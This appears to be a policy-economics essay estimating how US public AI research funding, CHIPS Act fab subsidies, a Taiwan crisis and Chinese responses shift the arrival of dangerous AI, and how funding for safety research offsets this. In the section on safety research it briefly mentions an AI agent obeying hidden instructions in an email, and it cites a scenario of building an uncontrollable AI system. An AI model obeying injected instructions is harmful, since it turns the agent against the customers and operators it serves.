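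Private spending on AI is much larger than public funding, though the best-known comparison exaggerates the gap. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024) compares the $340 billion that the global AI industry invested in 2021 with $1.5 billion in US government funding for academic AI research, a ratio of more than 225 to 1. But this sets investment of every kind worldwide against one country's support for universities. A fairer comparison is with one company's research budget. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that rate, OpenAI was spending about three times as much as the federal government spends on AI research.

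### How public money could speed up AI

Public money could bring AI capabilities forward through new ideas, trained researchers and cheaper compute.

Klyman and colleagues credit academics with nearly all of AI's core technologies, including AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system from the University of Toronto that started the deep-learning boom. Federal grants helped Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton develop reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts, beginning around 1980. AI companies now use it to train reasoning models, a use that reached the frontier more than four decades after that work began.

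More of the recent ideas have come from companies. Google researchers, for instance, invented the transformer, which accounts for most of the efficiency gains reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Universities produced more notable machine learning models than companies until 2014, but in 2023 companies produced 51 and universities 15, according to Klyman and colleagues. A grant made today is therefore less likely to lead to a major new method than one made in 1990. But academics publish their work, so a good idea from a university can help every AI company.

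Trained researchers reach the frontier more reliably. In 2020 nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry, compared with about half of those who chose between academia and industry in 2011. If the government spent $100 million a year on doctoral students, at $100,000 per student per year, it would support 1,000 students. With five-year doctorates, 200 would graduate each year, and about 140 of them would join companies at the 2020 rate. The first would finish in the early 2030s. If AI systems can do most AI research by then, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts suggest, the graduates will add much less than they would today.

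Public compute is too small to make much difference at the frontier. If the Energy Department got its $1.2 billion and spent it all on Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each, it could buy 40,000. That is 0.25% of the computing power operating worldwide at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s. Even if all 40,000 were used for frontier research, they would add less than a day's growth in computing power, which triples each year.

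While chips are scarce, the funding could even slow the frontier slightly. The department would buy from the same limited supply as AI companies, so its supercomputers would mostly move chips from frontier research to physics and chemistry. The same goes for the $2.5 billion in compute, model access and other help that companies have pledged to the Genesis Mission, since OpenAI or Google can't use the computing time it gives to fusion scientists for its next model.

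Paying for researchers to use commercial models could also speed up the frontier, because the payments become revenue for AI companies. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a market where the government subsidises a company that builds applications on another company's model. In some cases the model's developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy, so the application company pays more even with the subsidy. They didn't test this on real subsidies, but the result suggests that some money meant to make AI cheaper could end up in developers' research budgets.

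### Higher wages, displaced spending and lost talent

A research subsidy may increase total research by less than the amount spent. If the number of qualified researchers is fixed, a government that spends more on research mostly raises their pay. Research then becomes more expensive for companies, so they do less of it.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee used US wage data from the late 1960s to the early 1990s to show that scientists' and engineers' pay rose when federal research spending did, particularly in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that, because some of the money went to higher pay, the usual estimates of how much research public funding buys could be 30% to 50% too high.

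The supply of AI researchers also grows slowly, so some of Goolsbee's finding should apply to AI. But the federal government funded somewhere between a third and three-fifths of all American research in the period he studied, and it funds a far smaller share of AI research now. Companies' offers mainly determine pay in AI. Klyman and colleagues report that the average American computer science professor earned $113,000 a year, while AI research scientists at companies such as Meta earned $335,000. Grants can raise the pay of doctoral students and junior researchers, but they can hardly affect salaries at these companies.

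Training works against the wage effect in the long run because it increases the number of researchers. Funding students should therefore increase total research more than funding established scientists, though it takes longer.

Public money can also displace private spending directly. If the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for a project that Nvidia would have funded, Nvidia can spend the money on something else. This displacement is hard to detect in joint projects. For example, NSF reports that it put $75 million into open AI models for science and Nvidia put in $77 million. Nvidia's contribution counts as crowding in only if Nvidia wouldn't otherwise have spent the money on AI research.

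Grants may also keep talented people away from frontier companies. Klyman and colleagues say that top researchers leave universities partly because they can't get enough compute there. If NAIRR led some of them to stay, it would slow the frontier slightly. Whitfill and colleagues' research model, which gives researchers two-thirds of the weight in finding new algorithms, implies that having 1% fewer researchers at frontier companies would delay progress by about one day.

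### Evidence from other industries

The strongest evidence for crowding in comes from defence research. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied industries across rich countries and individual companies in France. They looked at changes in research funding that came from defence budgets, which governments set largely for military reasons. A simple comparison would be misleading, because governments may fund industries that are already growing.

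"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend roughly 4% to 6% more of their own money on research. Research employment also rose, so the extra spending didn't only raise wages. This conflicts with the strongest version of Goolsbee's argument, at least for an industry that can hire from elsewhere.

The result doesn't transfer easily to AI. Suppose the leading AI companies together spend $50 billion a year on research, which is probably low for 2026. If the result held, a 10% rise in federal AI research funding, or $420 million, would raise their spending by 4% to 6%, or $2 billion to $3 billion. Each public dollar would then attract about $5 to $7 from companies, which is hard to believe when they already have so much money of their own. The defence study also measured government money that companies spent, while federal AI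 money goes mostly to universities and laboratories. Companies lead only 19 of the first 278 Genesis projects, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*.

Medical research offers a closer parallel to university grants. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) compared research areas that had similar prospects but received different amounts of money because of quirks in the National Institutes of Health's rules. Every extra $10 million led drug and biotechnology companies to obtain two or three more patents. This shows that companies build on publicly funded science. But the effect in AI is probably smaller, because drug companies depend heavily on university biology, while frontier AI companies now develop most of their methods themselves.

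Grants have their clearest effect on small companies. *Financing Innovation* (Sabrina Howell, 2017) compared applicants that narrowly won Energy Department grants with applicants that narrowly missed out. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%, while larger grants at the next stage did little. A similar grant could launch an AI start-up, but it wouldn't change anything at a company that can raise billions.

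Taken together, these studies make it likely that public money adds to total AI research, but they say little about how much it adds at the frontier. A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. NSF and DARPA fund most of the government's general AI research, and their AI budgets come to $1.2 billion. If all of it were as useful to the frontier as company research, it would raise research effort by a fraction x of about 2.4%. On Whitfill and colleagues' model, the timeline effect is then

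0.95 × ln(1 + x) / (g + a)

years, where g is the growth rate of compute and a that of algorithms. If compute triples each year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, this comes to about 3.5 days. Applying Goolsbee's correction in full leaves 2.3 to 2.7 days. The cut that NSF proposes for 2027, $310 million, would delay the frontier by less than one day.

Much of the $1.2 billion pays for education, applications and safety, so these figures are probably too high on average. But they could be much too low in a particular case, because research progress is uneven. If one grant produced an advance as important as the transformer a year before companies would have found it, that would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

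### What the research is about

Most federal AI money goes to using AI, and much less to making general AI systems more capable. The National Institutes of Health account for 30% of the total, the largest share of any agency. The first Genesis projects cover subjects such as nuclear energy, rare earths and particle accelerators, and the largest is a $60 million project to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. Another $159 million will fund 12 projects on subjects from fusion to quantum magnets, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026).

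These projects are unlikely to speed up general AI much, but they could affect dangerous capabilities in particular fields. The 12 include a plan to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for training AI models, and tools for designing enzymes. Their stated uses include hardier crops and useful microbes, but better biological design tools could also help someone with harmful aims. That risk doesn't depend on when general AI arrives.

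One part of the Energy Department's work is closer to the frontier. Congress has given the department money to work with companies on what it calls "state-of-the-art self-improving AI models" for science. FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reports that in December 2025 the department announced $320 million for a science cloud, a consortium on AI models and related projects. If this work produces better methods for AI to improve itself, the partner companies could presumably use them elsewhere.

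No federal budget gives a total for AI safety research. The National Science and Technology Council lists work on making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer, and NSF lists interpretability and control, but neither gives a dollar amount. A broad estimate might include the main AI budget of NIST, which develops standards and tests ($47 million in fiscal 2025), and all AI-related research on cybersecurity and privacy ($200 million). Together these come to $247 million, or 6% of federal funding for AI research. This total includes a lot of ordinary security work, such as using AI to detect intruders, but leaves out safety research within the main NSF and DARPA budgets.

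A narrow count gives a far smaller figure. In 2023 NSF and the charity Open Philanthropy started a $20 million programme on the safety of AI systems that learn. That is $10 million a year over two years, and not all of it was public money.

Some public money for AI security is also shrinking. The Energy Department office that protects energy systems from cyberattack had $33.5 million for AI work in fiscal 2025 and $25.5 million in 2026, and it requested $17.8 million for 2027.

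### How the mix changes the sign

A small amount of funding for safety could outweigh a much larger amount for capabilities, because the safety field is much smaller. If everyone else spends $500 million a year on AI safety research and, as before, $50 billion on capabilities, the $1.2 billion from NSF and DARPA adds at most 2.4% to capability research, while $12 million would add 2.4% to safety research.

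If 1% more safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by as much as 1% more capability research raises it, the two effects cancel when the government spends about $12 million on safety. The narrow count of $10 million is just below that, and the wide count of $247 million is far above it. If 1% more capability research instead raises the risk ten times as much as 1% more safety research lowers it, the government needs to spend about $120 million on safety for the effects to cancel. Whether public funding raises or lowers the risk overall then depends on how much of the wide count is relevant to catastrophic risk, which nobody seems to have worked out.

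How public funding is divided between general AI research and safety research matters more than the total. Moving $100 million from general AI research to safety would cut capability research by 0.2% and raise safety research by 20%. The benefit would be smaller if universities couldn't use the extra money well, for instance because they lacked access to frontier models. But the difference between the two percentages is so large that the shift would very likely still lower risk.

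One objection is that safety research also makes AI systems more useful. A company whose AI agent obeys hidden instructions in an email can't safely give it access to customers' accounts. If publicly funded researchers fix the problem, the company can sell the agent to more people and spend the revenue on chips. Wider use is also one of the government's aims. The National Science and Technology Council says agencies fund tests and standards partly so that AI will be "widely adopted", and that they develop benchmarks "to spur AI development".

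Safety research speeds up the frontier when it raises AI companies' revenue, but probably only modestly. Wider use of an existing model doesn't by itself make the next one more capable. If compute triples each year and the added revenue buys 1% more of it, the frontier would move forward by about three days. Raising revenue that much would take a large commercial success, and the research would also have made systems already in use less dangerous.

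The objection is also weakest for research that companies are unlikely to fund themselves. Companies have good reason to pay for safety research that helps them sell products, so a grant for it may only replace their own spending. They have less reason to pay for tests that might delay a release, such as checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A grant for those tests is more likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen, and less likely to speed up sales.

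## How a Taiwan crisis and China's response change the estimate

The estimates so far assume that Taiwan keeps making chips. If a war or blockade stopped it, the world's compute would grow far more slowly, and fabs in other countries would shorten the resulting delay to AI. Relocation hardly counted in the earlier estimates because moving a fab from Taiwan to Arizona adds nothing to world output in a normal year, but in a crisis that fab could be one of the few still running.

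### US fabs as insurance

The value of this insurance is the probability of a disruption times the delay that the American fabs would avoid:

V = p × (delay without the fabs − delay with them).

With a 5% chance of disruption and 12 months of delay avoided, V is 0.6 months, or 18 days. That is slightly more than the 16 days gained from 5% more compute when compute triples every year. Like the extra compute, this insurance makes dangerous AI arrive sooner on average, because a war would delay it and the fabs would shorten that delay. Someone who wants AI to arrive later should count the insurance as a drawback.

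Both numbers in the example are invented. Published estimates of the probability are mostly higher than 5%, though they cover different events. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites odds of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030, from Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) reports that many analysts see a double-digit probability of an invasion within a decade.

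A blockade of Taiwan seems more likely than an invasion. American and Taiwanese experts surveyed by Lin, Hart and colleagues held this view about the next five years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 86 forecasters in late 2025 gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade by 2030 and 70% by 2035. The site's estimate for China controlling at least half of Taiwan before 2030 was only 13%. The two forecasts are compatible because a blockade can fail or end in a deal.

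US intelligence agencies sound calmer than the forecasters. In March 2026 they judged that China doesn't plan to invade in 2027, has no fixed timeline for unification, and has officials who recognise a high risk of failure, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027 (Army Times, 2026). These judgements about plans and abilities don't translate into a probability, but they are a reason to treat the forecasters' numbers as high.

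A war can't delay a capability that already exists, so p has to be the chance that the disruption comes first. Brendan Halstead forecasts a 60% chance of the automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which allows a rough correction. Part of the period that Manifold's 37% covers has passed without a war, so 30% is probably a fairer figure now. If the chance that the automated coder doesn't exist yet falls evenly from 100% today to 40% in January 2030, it averages 70% over the period, and multiplying 30% by that gives 21%. The Metaculus forecast adds another 30 percentage points for a first blockade between 2030 and 2035. The chance that the automated coder doesn't exist yet averages about 30% over those years, which reduces the 30 points to 9.

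### What American fabs could supply alone

The other input is the delay that American fabs would prevent, which depends on how long the shortage lasts and how much of the usual supply they could replace. If they deliver a fraction f of the normal number of accelerators during a shortage of D months, developers receive about as many chips as they would in f × D normal months, so the fabs prevent roughly f × D months of delay.

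For D, the forum post cites a report that estimates other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a much more pessimistic discussion, in which world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A short blockade would do much less damage. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* describes a confidential 2022 industry report that found many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months. Data centres would also keep running on the accelerators they already had, so a short blockade would limit the growth of AI companies' compute rather than reduce it.

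The best current figure for f comes from Handel Jones, who runs a chip research firm. According to UDN, he told the *New York Times* that the Arizona site processes about 30,000 wafers a month, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers in Taiwan. He put Arizona at 10% to 12% of TSMC's worldwide supply and said, in essence, that it helps but doesn't change much.

Even that share would be too high if a crisis came tomorrow, because every chip made in Arizona still has to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. In July, Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that some of Nvidia's flagship GPUs were making this trip. Under a blockade, Arizona would keep producing wafers, but they would pile up. Intel's packaging lines could take some of them, though customers would first have to adapt their designs.

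The packaging gap should narrow around the end of the decade. TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging company, have signed a ten-year agreement to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). The second phase of Amkor's site there will almost triple its cleanroom space, but Amkor doesn't expect to finish it before the end of 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMKR Stock Gains After-Hours*. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, thought the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

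Two other dependencies would remain, on Taiwan for new processes and on South Korea for most memory. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan, and a good part of its advantage reportedly rests on what a small number of engineers know. The Arizona fabs could probably keep running their existing processes but would struggle to introduce new ones. They are also already behind. Taiwanese law requires fabs abroad to lag by at least one generation, and Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process that TSMC still runs only in Taiwan. South Korea's memory makers might not deliver normally either, since one estimate in the Insurance Journal (2026) is that a Taiwan war would cut the country's GDP by 23% in the first year.

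By the early 2030s Arizona's share will be larger. TSMC's current plans put at most 30% of its new leading-edge and packaging plants in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants American fabs to meet 40% and then 50% of the country's demand for cutting-edge chips, up from less than 2%, according to Mint. Jacobs writes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that current projects will raise American capacity by about half by 2030 but leave it at around 10% of world output, counting chips of every kind. The table uses a generous 25% for the early 2030s.

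| Crisis | Chance it comes before the capability | Length of shortage | Share US fabs could supply | Delay avoided | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | – | – | 12 months | 18 days |
| Before 2030, packaging only in Taiwan | 21% | 20 months | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Before 2030, packaging found elsewhere | 21% | 20 months | 11% | 2.2 months | 14 days |
| 2030 to 2034, short blockade | 9% | 3 months | 25% | 0.75 months | 2 days |
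| 2030 to 2034, long cut-off | 9% | 20 months | 25% | 5 months | 14 days |

The 14-day figures are close to an upper limit, because they assume that every invasion or blockade in the forecasts stops Taiwan's output for 20 months. They could still be too low if the government sent every Arizona wafer to AI companies in an emergency, including wafers now meant for phones. If AI normally takes half of TSMC's advanced wafers (an assumed figure), that would double f.

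The subsidies are also responsible for only part of the Arizona site, since tariff threats and pressure from two presidents have helped it grow. Mickle thinks warnings, subsidies and threats all made little difference to where American companies buy their chips. If subsidies account for half of the capacity that would otherwise be in Taiwan, the largest entries fall to about a week.

An insurance effect of a week is still comparable with the ordinary effect. For chips that arrive in the early 2030s, 5% more compute had an expected value of at most 8 to 10 days, and it required two fabs that nobody would otherwise have built. The insurance effect requires only fabs that would otherwise have been built abroad. It could easily be the larger effect if the gloomier forecasts of the shortage are right. A five-year shortage in the early 2030s would make American fabs worth about a year of progress,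 and a 9% chance of that is worth about a month.

The time a war would add would also be less useful for safety work. According to the forum post, if leaders recognised the importance of advanced AI during a conflict, there would be attacks on fabs and data centres, secret government projects and little room for safety research. Removing a month of wartime delay therefore probably does less harm than removing a month of peace.

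### Whether moving fabs makes war more likely

All of this takes the probability of war as given, but moving fabs out of Taiwan could change it. Many people in Taiwan and Washington believe in a "silicon shield", the theory that China and the United States both depend so heavily on Taiwan's chips that China hesitates to attack and the United States would defend the island. If they are right, each fab built in Arizona would weaken that deterrent.

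Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, made this argument four months after the CHIPS Act passed. Hsu (2022) accepted that TSMC had good reasons to build abroad, but thought that going too far would leave Taiwan exposed. Modern Diplomacy's *The 'Silicon Drain'* (2025) goes further, arguing that Washington has moved from buying Taiwan's chips to acquiring the skills behind them, and so endangers an arrangement that has kept the peace for decades. Taiwan's government seems to share some of this concern. According to the World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, the *New York Times* described the rule that keeps overseas fabs a generation behind as part of a strategy to keep the United States and its allies willing to defend the island.

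The opposing camp thinks American fabs tie the United States and Taiwan together. Ketagalan Media (2026) argues that once Taiwanese companies are part of American production, Washington has more reason to prevent any disruption. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that closer work between American and Taiwanese companies could reinforce the shield. It cites the January 2026 trade agreement, in which Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) rejects the idea of a shield, arguing that Taiwan's real protection is its democracy, alliances and armed forces, and that TSMC becomes more valuable to the world when it stops being a single point of failure.

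Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, offer a more precise theory of how chips deter war. They found in an earlier study that trade still discourages armed conflict, but that the effect depends on whether the traded goods sit at chokepoints that have no substitute. Unlike a captured oil field, a captured TSMC fab would soon stop producing, because it needs machines from the Netherlands and chemicals from Japan. If TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they write, China would have a reason to invade and take the fabs. On this theory, moving some fabs to Arizona reduces Taiwan's protection only a little, because the chokepoints were never in Taiwan.

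Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry that China might care more about depriving the United States of Taiwan's fabs than about having them for itself, in which case it wouldn't matter whether a captured fab worked. Export controls have cut China off from the best Taiwanese chips, so it now has less to lose if they disappear. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they might see an attack on Taiwan as a way to achieve unification and prevent that lead at the same time. American fabs would eventually remove this motive, but until they are ready, China faces a shrinking window in which an attack would still badly hurt American AI.

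The subsidies might therefore raise the risk of war for some years and lower it afterwards, and slow construction would prolong the years of higher risk. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that politics will matter most in China's decision, and that Beijing may think the talk of imminent human-level AI is overblown. That suggests any effect on the risk of war is small in either direction.

The economic estimates also suggest that most of the deterrent would survive. In the Insurance Journal's figures, a war would cut GDP by 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States. The confidential industry report that Mickle describes put the losses at 16% and 11%. Fabs in Arizona reduce the American loss but barely change China's, so China keeps its own economic reason for restraint. The fear that these fabs weaken the shield therefore depends on America's willingness to fight being strongly tied to chips,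 and on Chinese leaders believing that it is.

Quite a small change in the probability of war would reverse the insurance effect. With American fabs, a war delays AI by (1 − f) × D months, and without them by D. The expected delay is the same in both cases if the fabs raise the probability of war by

Δp = p × f / (1 − f).

For the long cut-off in the early 2030s, with p at 9% and f at 25%, Δp is 3 percentage points. If moving fabs raises the chance of war by more than that, the subsidies delay AI on average. That delay would not be good news, because a war between two nuclear powers would be a catastrophe whatever it did to AI. If moving fabs makes war less likely, AI arrives sooner, so the risk from AI rises while the risk from war falls.

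### What China's subsidies respond to

China could also answer American subsidies with its own. More public money for Chinese chips would mean more compute in China, and perhaps a closer race.

The largest sum is the $47.5 billion in the 2024 third round of China's national chip fund, as 박 reports. Gelsinger's comparison of the fund with the CHIPS Act's manufacturing budget somewhat overstates China's effort, because the fund buys stakes in companies to earn a return, whereas the American grants are mostly gifts. The comparison also leaves out the US Section 48D tax credit. But Chinese chipmakers get tax breaks and money from local governments too.

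The city of Beijing has committed 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year in computing subsidies for companies that offer services based on large AI models, and Shenzhen, Shanghai, Chengdu and several other cities have similar programmes (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*). Beijing's subsidy would buy fewer than 500 Nvidia H100s a year. As long as advanced chips are scarce in China, much of the money probably raises the price of computing time without increasing the supply.

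This spending counts against American subsidies only if it is a response to them. It could also have two other causes, one of which is China's existing plans. Before the CHIPS Act, China had already launched two rounds of its chip fund, in 2014 and 2019, and published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The fund's three rounds raised about 139 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan. If the third had grown over the second by the same percentage as the second over the first, it would have raised about 300 billion. That leaves 44 billion yuan, or $6 billion, for anything new that happened between 2019 and 2024. Two earlier rounds make a weak trend, but it is hard to conclude from these numbers that the fund exists because of American subsidies.

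Export controls are the other candidate, and there is a strong case that they explain whatever part of China's response is still unexplained. In October 2022, two months after the CHIPS Act became law, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines to make them. The two policies came too close together for timing alone to separate their effects. But only the controls deprived China of products that it then had to make for itself. They also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the better foreign product.

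Chinese companies' accounts of their problems fit this. In 2024 the head of Huawei's cloud business spoke of limited computing power, and DeepSeek's chief executive has named access to advanced chips as his company's biggest challenge, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. Foreign analysts tend to agree. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether China might double the output of chipmakers such as SMIC, and presents this as a response to tighter export controls and lost access to TSMC. American subsidies may also have had an effect, since a Chinese official who wanted a bigger budget could have pointed to the CHIPS Act. But there is direct evidence that China responded to the controls, and no evidence of comparable quality that it responded to the subsidies.

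The effects of the controls probably shouldn't count against the subsidies, even if both are parts of one strategy. The two have separate legal bases, and the administration could have imposed the controls without any new fabs. The effects would count if domestic fabs made Washington more willing to impose controls, for instance because it had less to fear from Chinese retaliation.

Export controls change who gets compute much faster than a new fab can. In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed them and allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. IFP, an American think tank, calculates that every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, if the supply of the memory that both chips use is fixed. At that rate, selling about 850,000 H200s to China would delay 640,000 B200s. A large new 3-nanometre fab might add that many accelerators in a year,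 although they would be a faster model. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) concludes that scarcity gives the United States more leverage over where each chip goes, and more reason to use it. A government that cared mainly about its lead over China would gain more from export controls in 2027 than from any fab it could start subsidising now.

### Limits on expanding in China

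A company that accepts a CHIPS Act grant agrees not to expand advanced chip production materially in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. Under the Commerce Department's final rule of September 2023, an expansion is material if it raises a plant's capacity by more than 5%. For older kinds of chip, a recipient may add up to 10% to an existing plant's capacity, or build a new plant if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in the host country. A company that breaks the agreement can lose its whole grant. Similarly, a company may have to repay the Section 48D credit if it expands in China within ten years.

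The limits matter most for TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which all have fabs in China. If one of them had a plant there that processed 100,000 advanced memory wafers a month, it could add only 5,000 a month and would have to build any further capacity elsewhere. If building elsewhere costs more or takes longer, the world gets slightly fewer memory chips, or gets them later, and AI slows down a little. The limits have no effect if the company would have expanded in South Korea anyway.

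The export controls already restrict which machines these companies can bring into China, so the CHIPS Act limits probably add little. The limits would matter more if a later administration dropped the controls, because the grant agreements would stay in force. They also don't bind Chinese companies, which take no American money. When SK Hynix can't expand in China, a Chinese memory maker may build the plant instead, with help from the national fund. China would then get somewhat worse chips for a few years but end up with a stronger industry of its own.

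### Whether a larger lead would help

Many supporters of American chipmaking hope it will keep the United States ahead of China in AI. President Trump has argued that domestic chip production is critical to that lead, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. Some people who worry about AI risk want a lead because it would give American companies time to make a dangerous system safe before a Chinese rival catches up. Companies that are six months ahead could spend several months on that work, while a two-week lead would leave too little time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024).

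Subsidies can help in this way only if they increase the lead. In peacetime that takes extra chips, because, security concerns aside, American companies can buy from Taiwan as easily as from Arizona. If subsidies gave American developers 5% more compute and Chinese developers no extra, and American developers' compute tripled every year, the lead would grow by at most 16 days. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick put the best Chinese models only a few months behind, so 16 days would be a noticeable but not large addition.

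The same 5% that adds 16 days to the lead also brings the dangerous capability forward by 16 days. If the leading company then pauses for 16 days, the capability goes into use on the same date as it would have without the subsidy. The only difference is that safety researchers have spent those days working with a more advanced model. That could well be useful, since the problems may not become clear until then. But if the company pauses for less than 16 days, or never pauses, the subsidy leaves less time before the capability goes into use. The argument for a lead therefore depends on Americans using it to slow down, and on China not erasing it by stealing the model.

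In a war over Taiwan, where chips are made would affect the US lead over China, but sources disagree about whether the war would shrink or widen that lead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an invasion to hurt AI in the West much more than in China, because the West would lose its supply of new chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is less sure, because China also gets much of its compute from Taiwan, directly or through smugglers, and the United States would stop selling chips to China. American companies would start with the larger stock of chips and keep whatever the Arizona fabs and Intel could produce. The post also says China might threaten a blockade to win looser export controls. American fabs would weaken that threat, which may be their most useful contribution to the lead.

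The case against seeking a lead is that China will respond. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to take control of AI development worldwide. For this to end well, the project has to, among other things, stay ahead, avoid a war, keep the technology from terrorists and avoid building a system that nobody can control. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high in this scenario, and list an arms race among its drawbacks. They would prefer that countries agree to build the means to halt AI development, and then halt it.

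Their ratings apply to a government crash programme. A tax credit for fabs is a long way from that, and China may not see it as a move in an AI race at all. The race argument needs China to respond to American progress by speeding up, and then needs the United States to respond to China. A small model shows how much depends on the strength of these responses. Suppose a subsidy brings American AI forward by x days, and each country speeds up by r days for every day that the other does. Once the responses have worked through, the United States is ahead of its old schedule by

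x / (1 − r²)

days, China by r times as much, and the American lead has grown by x / (1 + r).

| Days, for a subsidy worth 10 days | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI arrives earlier by | 10 | 13 | 53 |
| Chinese AI arrives earlier by | 0 | 7 | 47 |
| American lead grows by | 10 | 7 | 5 |

If responses are weak, the United States gets most of the lead it paid for and the total acceleration is small. If they are strong, a subsidy worth 10 days brings AI forward by more than seven weeks and gives the United States 5 days of lead. Nobody has measured r for chip subsidies. The history of the chip fund suggests that it is low, since most of the Chinese spending has other explanations. It could be much higher for policies that look to Beijing like a bid for supremacy in AI, and American presidents make chip subsidies harder to distinguish from such policies when they open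 chip factories with speeches about winning the AI race.

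## Whether faster progress also means more danger

If a subsidy brings dangerous AI forward by ten days, everyone trying to make AI safe has ten fewer days to work. The harm depends on what they would have achieved in that time, and on how close the lost days are to the arrival of dangerous AI.

### What extra time is worth

Grace thinks that even a year or two of delay could be very valuable. Safety research and policy work would continue during the delay. Relations between countries change often, so an agreement that is impossible now may become possible within a year. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020, and people who win one year of delay may use it to win more. A year also gives the world eight billion person-years, and the delay would help if even a tiny fraction of them were spent usefully.

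Lawmakers may need the time even more than researchers do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes political institutions as very slow. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A big law can take that long to draft, pass and bring into force.

These arguments are about years, while a chip subsidy probably speeds up AI progress by days or weeks. A speedup of ten days would still mean small losses in safety research and lawmaking. If the world spends $500 million a year on AI safety research, it spends about $14 million in ten days. If an important AI law has a 50% chance of taking effect at some point in a given five-year period, the chance that it does so in any particular ten days is about 0.3%.

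*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that converts lost days into risk. The model defines the hazard as the chance that a catastrophe happens in the next month if it hasn't happened yet. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the hazard of every later AI system by e^(−S). At the usual level of effort, S grows by 0.086 a month, so losing ten days leaves S lower by 0.028 and the hazard about 2.9% higher. A chance of catastrophe that would have been 75% rises to 76%, and one that would have been 10% rises to 10.3%.

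Gan chose 0.086 to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project that strict safety rules, which cause about a year of delay, would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Ten ordinary days without such rules may well lower the risk by less than 0.086 implies. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, and a subsidy's effect on risk is roughly proportional to that number.

If safety research achieved nothing, slower progress would only expose the world to each dangerous system for longer. In Gan's scenario, the takeoff from the automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months. If limiting the compute for capabilities research stretched this to 30 months, and safety research still achieved nothing, the chance of catastrophe would rise by 5.4 percentage points.

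Delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that safe AI might remove. Grace quotes Nick Beckstead, who argued in 2015 that, for this reason, faster AI could reduce total exposure to extreme risks. If pandemics and nuclear war together carry a 0.2% chance of global catastrophe each year (an invented figure), ten days of exposure adds about 0.005 percentage points. That is a fiftieth of the 0.3 points above, so faster AI would reduce total risk only if safety research were far less productive than Gan assumes, or if the risk from AI were very low to begin with.

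### The last period before dangerous AI

Researchers can do some safety work years before dangerous AI exists, but other work has to wait until they have systems that resemble it. Politicians may also not take the risk seriously until they can see it. The danger therefore depends partly on how long dangerous AI takes to arrive, and partly on how long people can study similar systems before it does.

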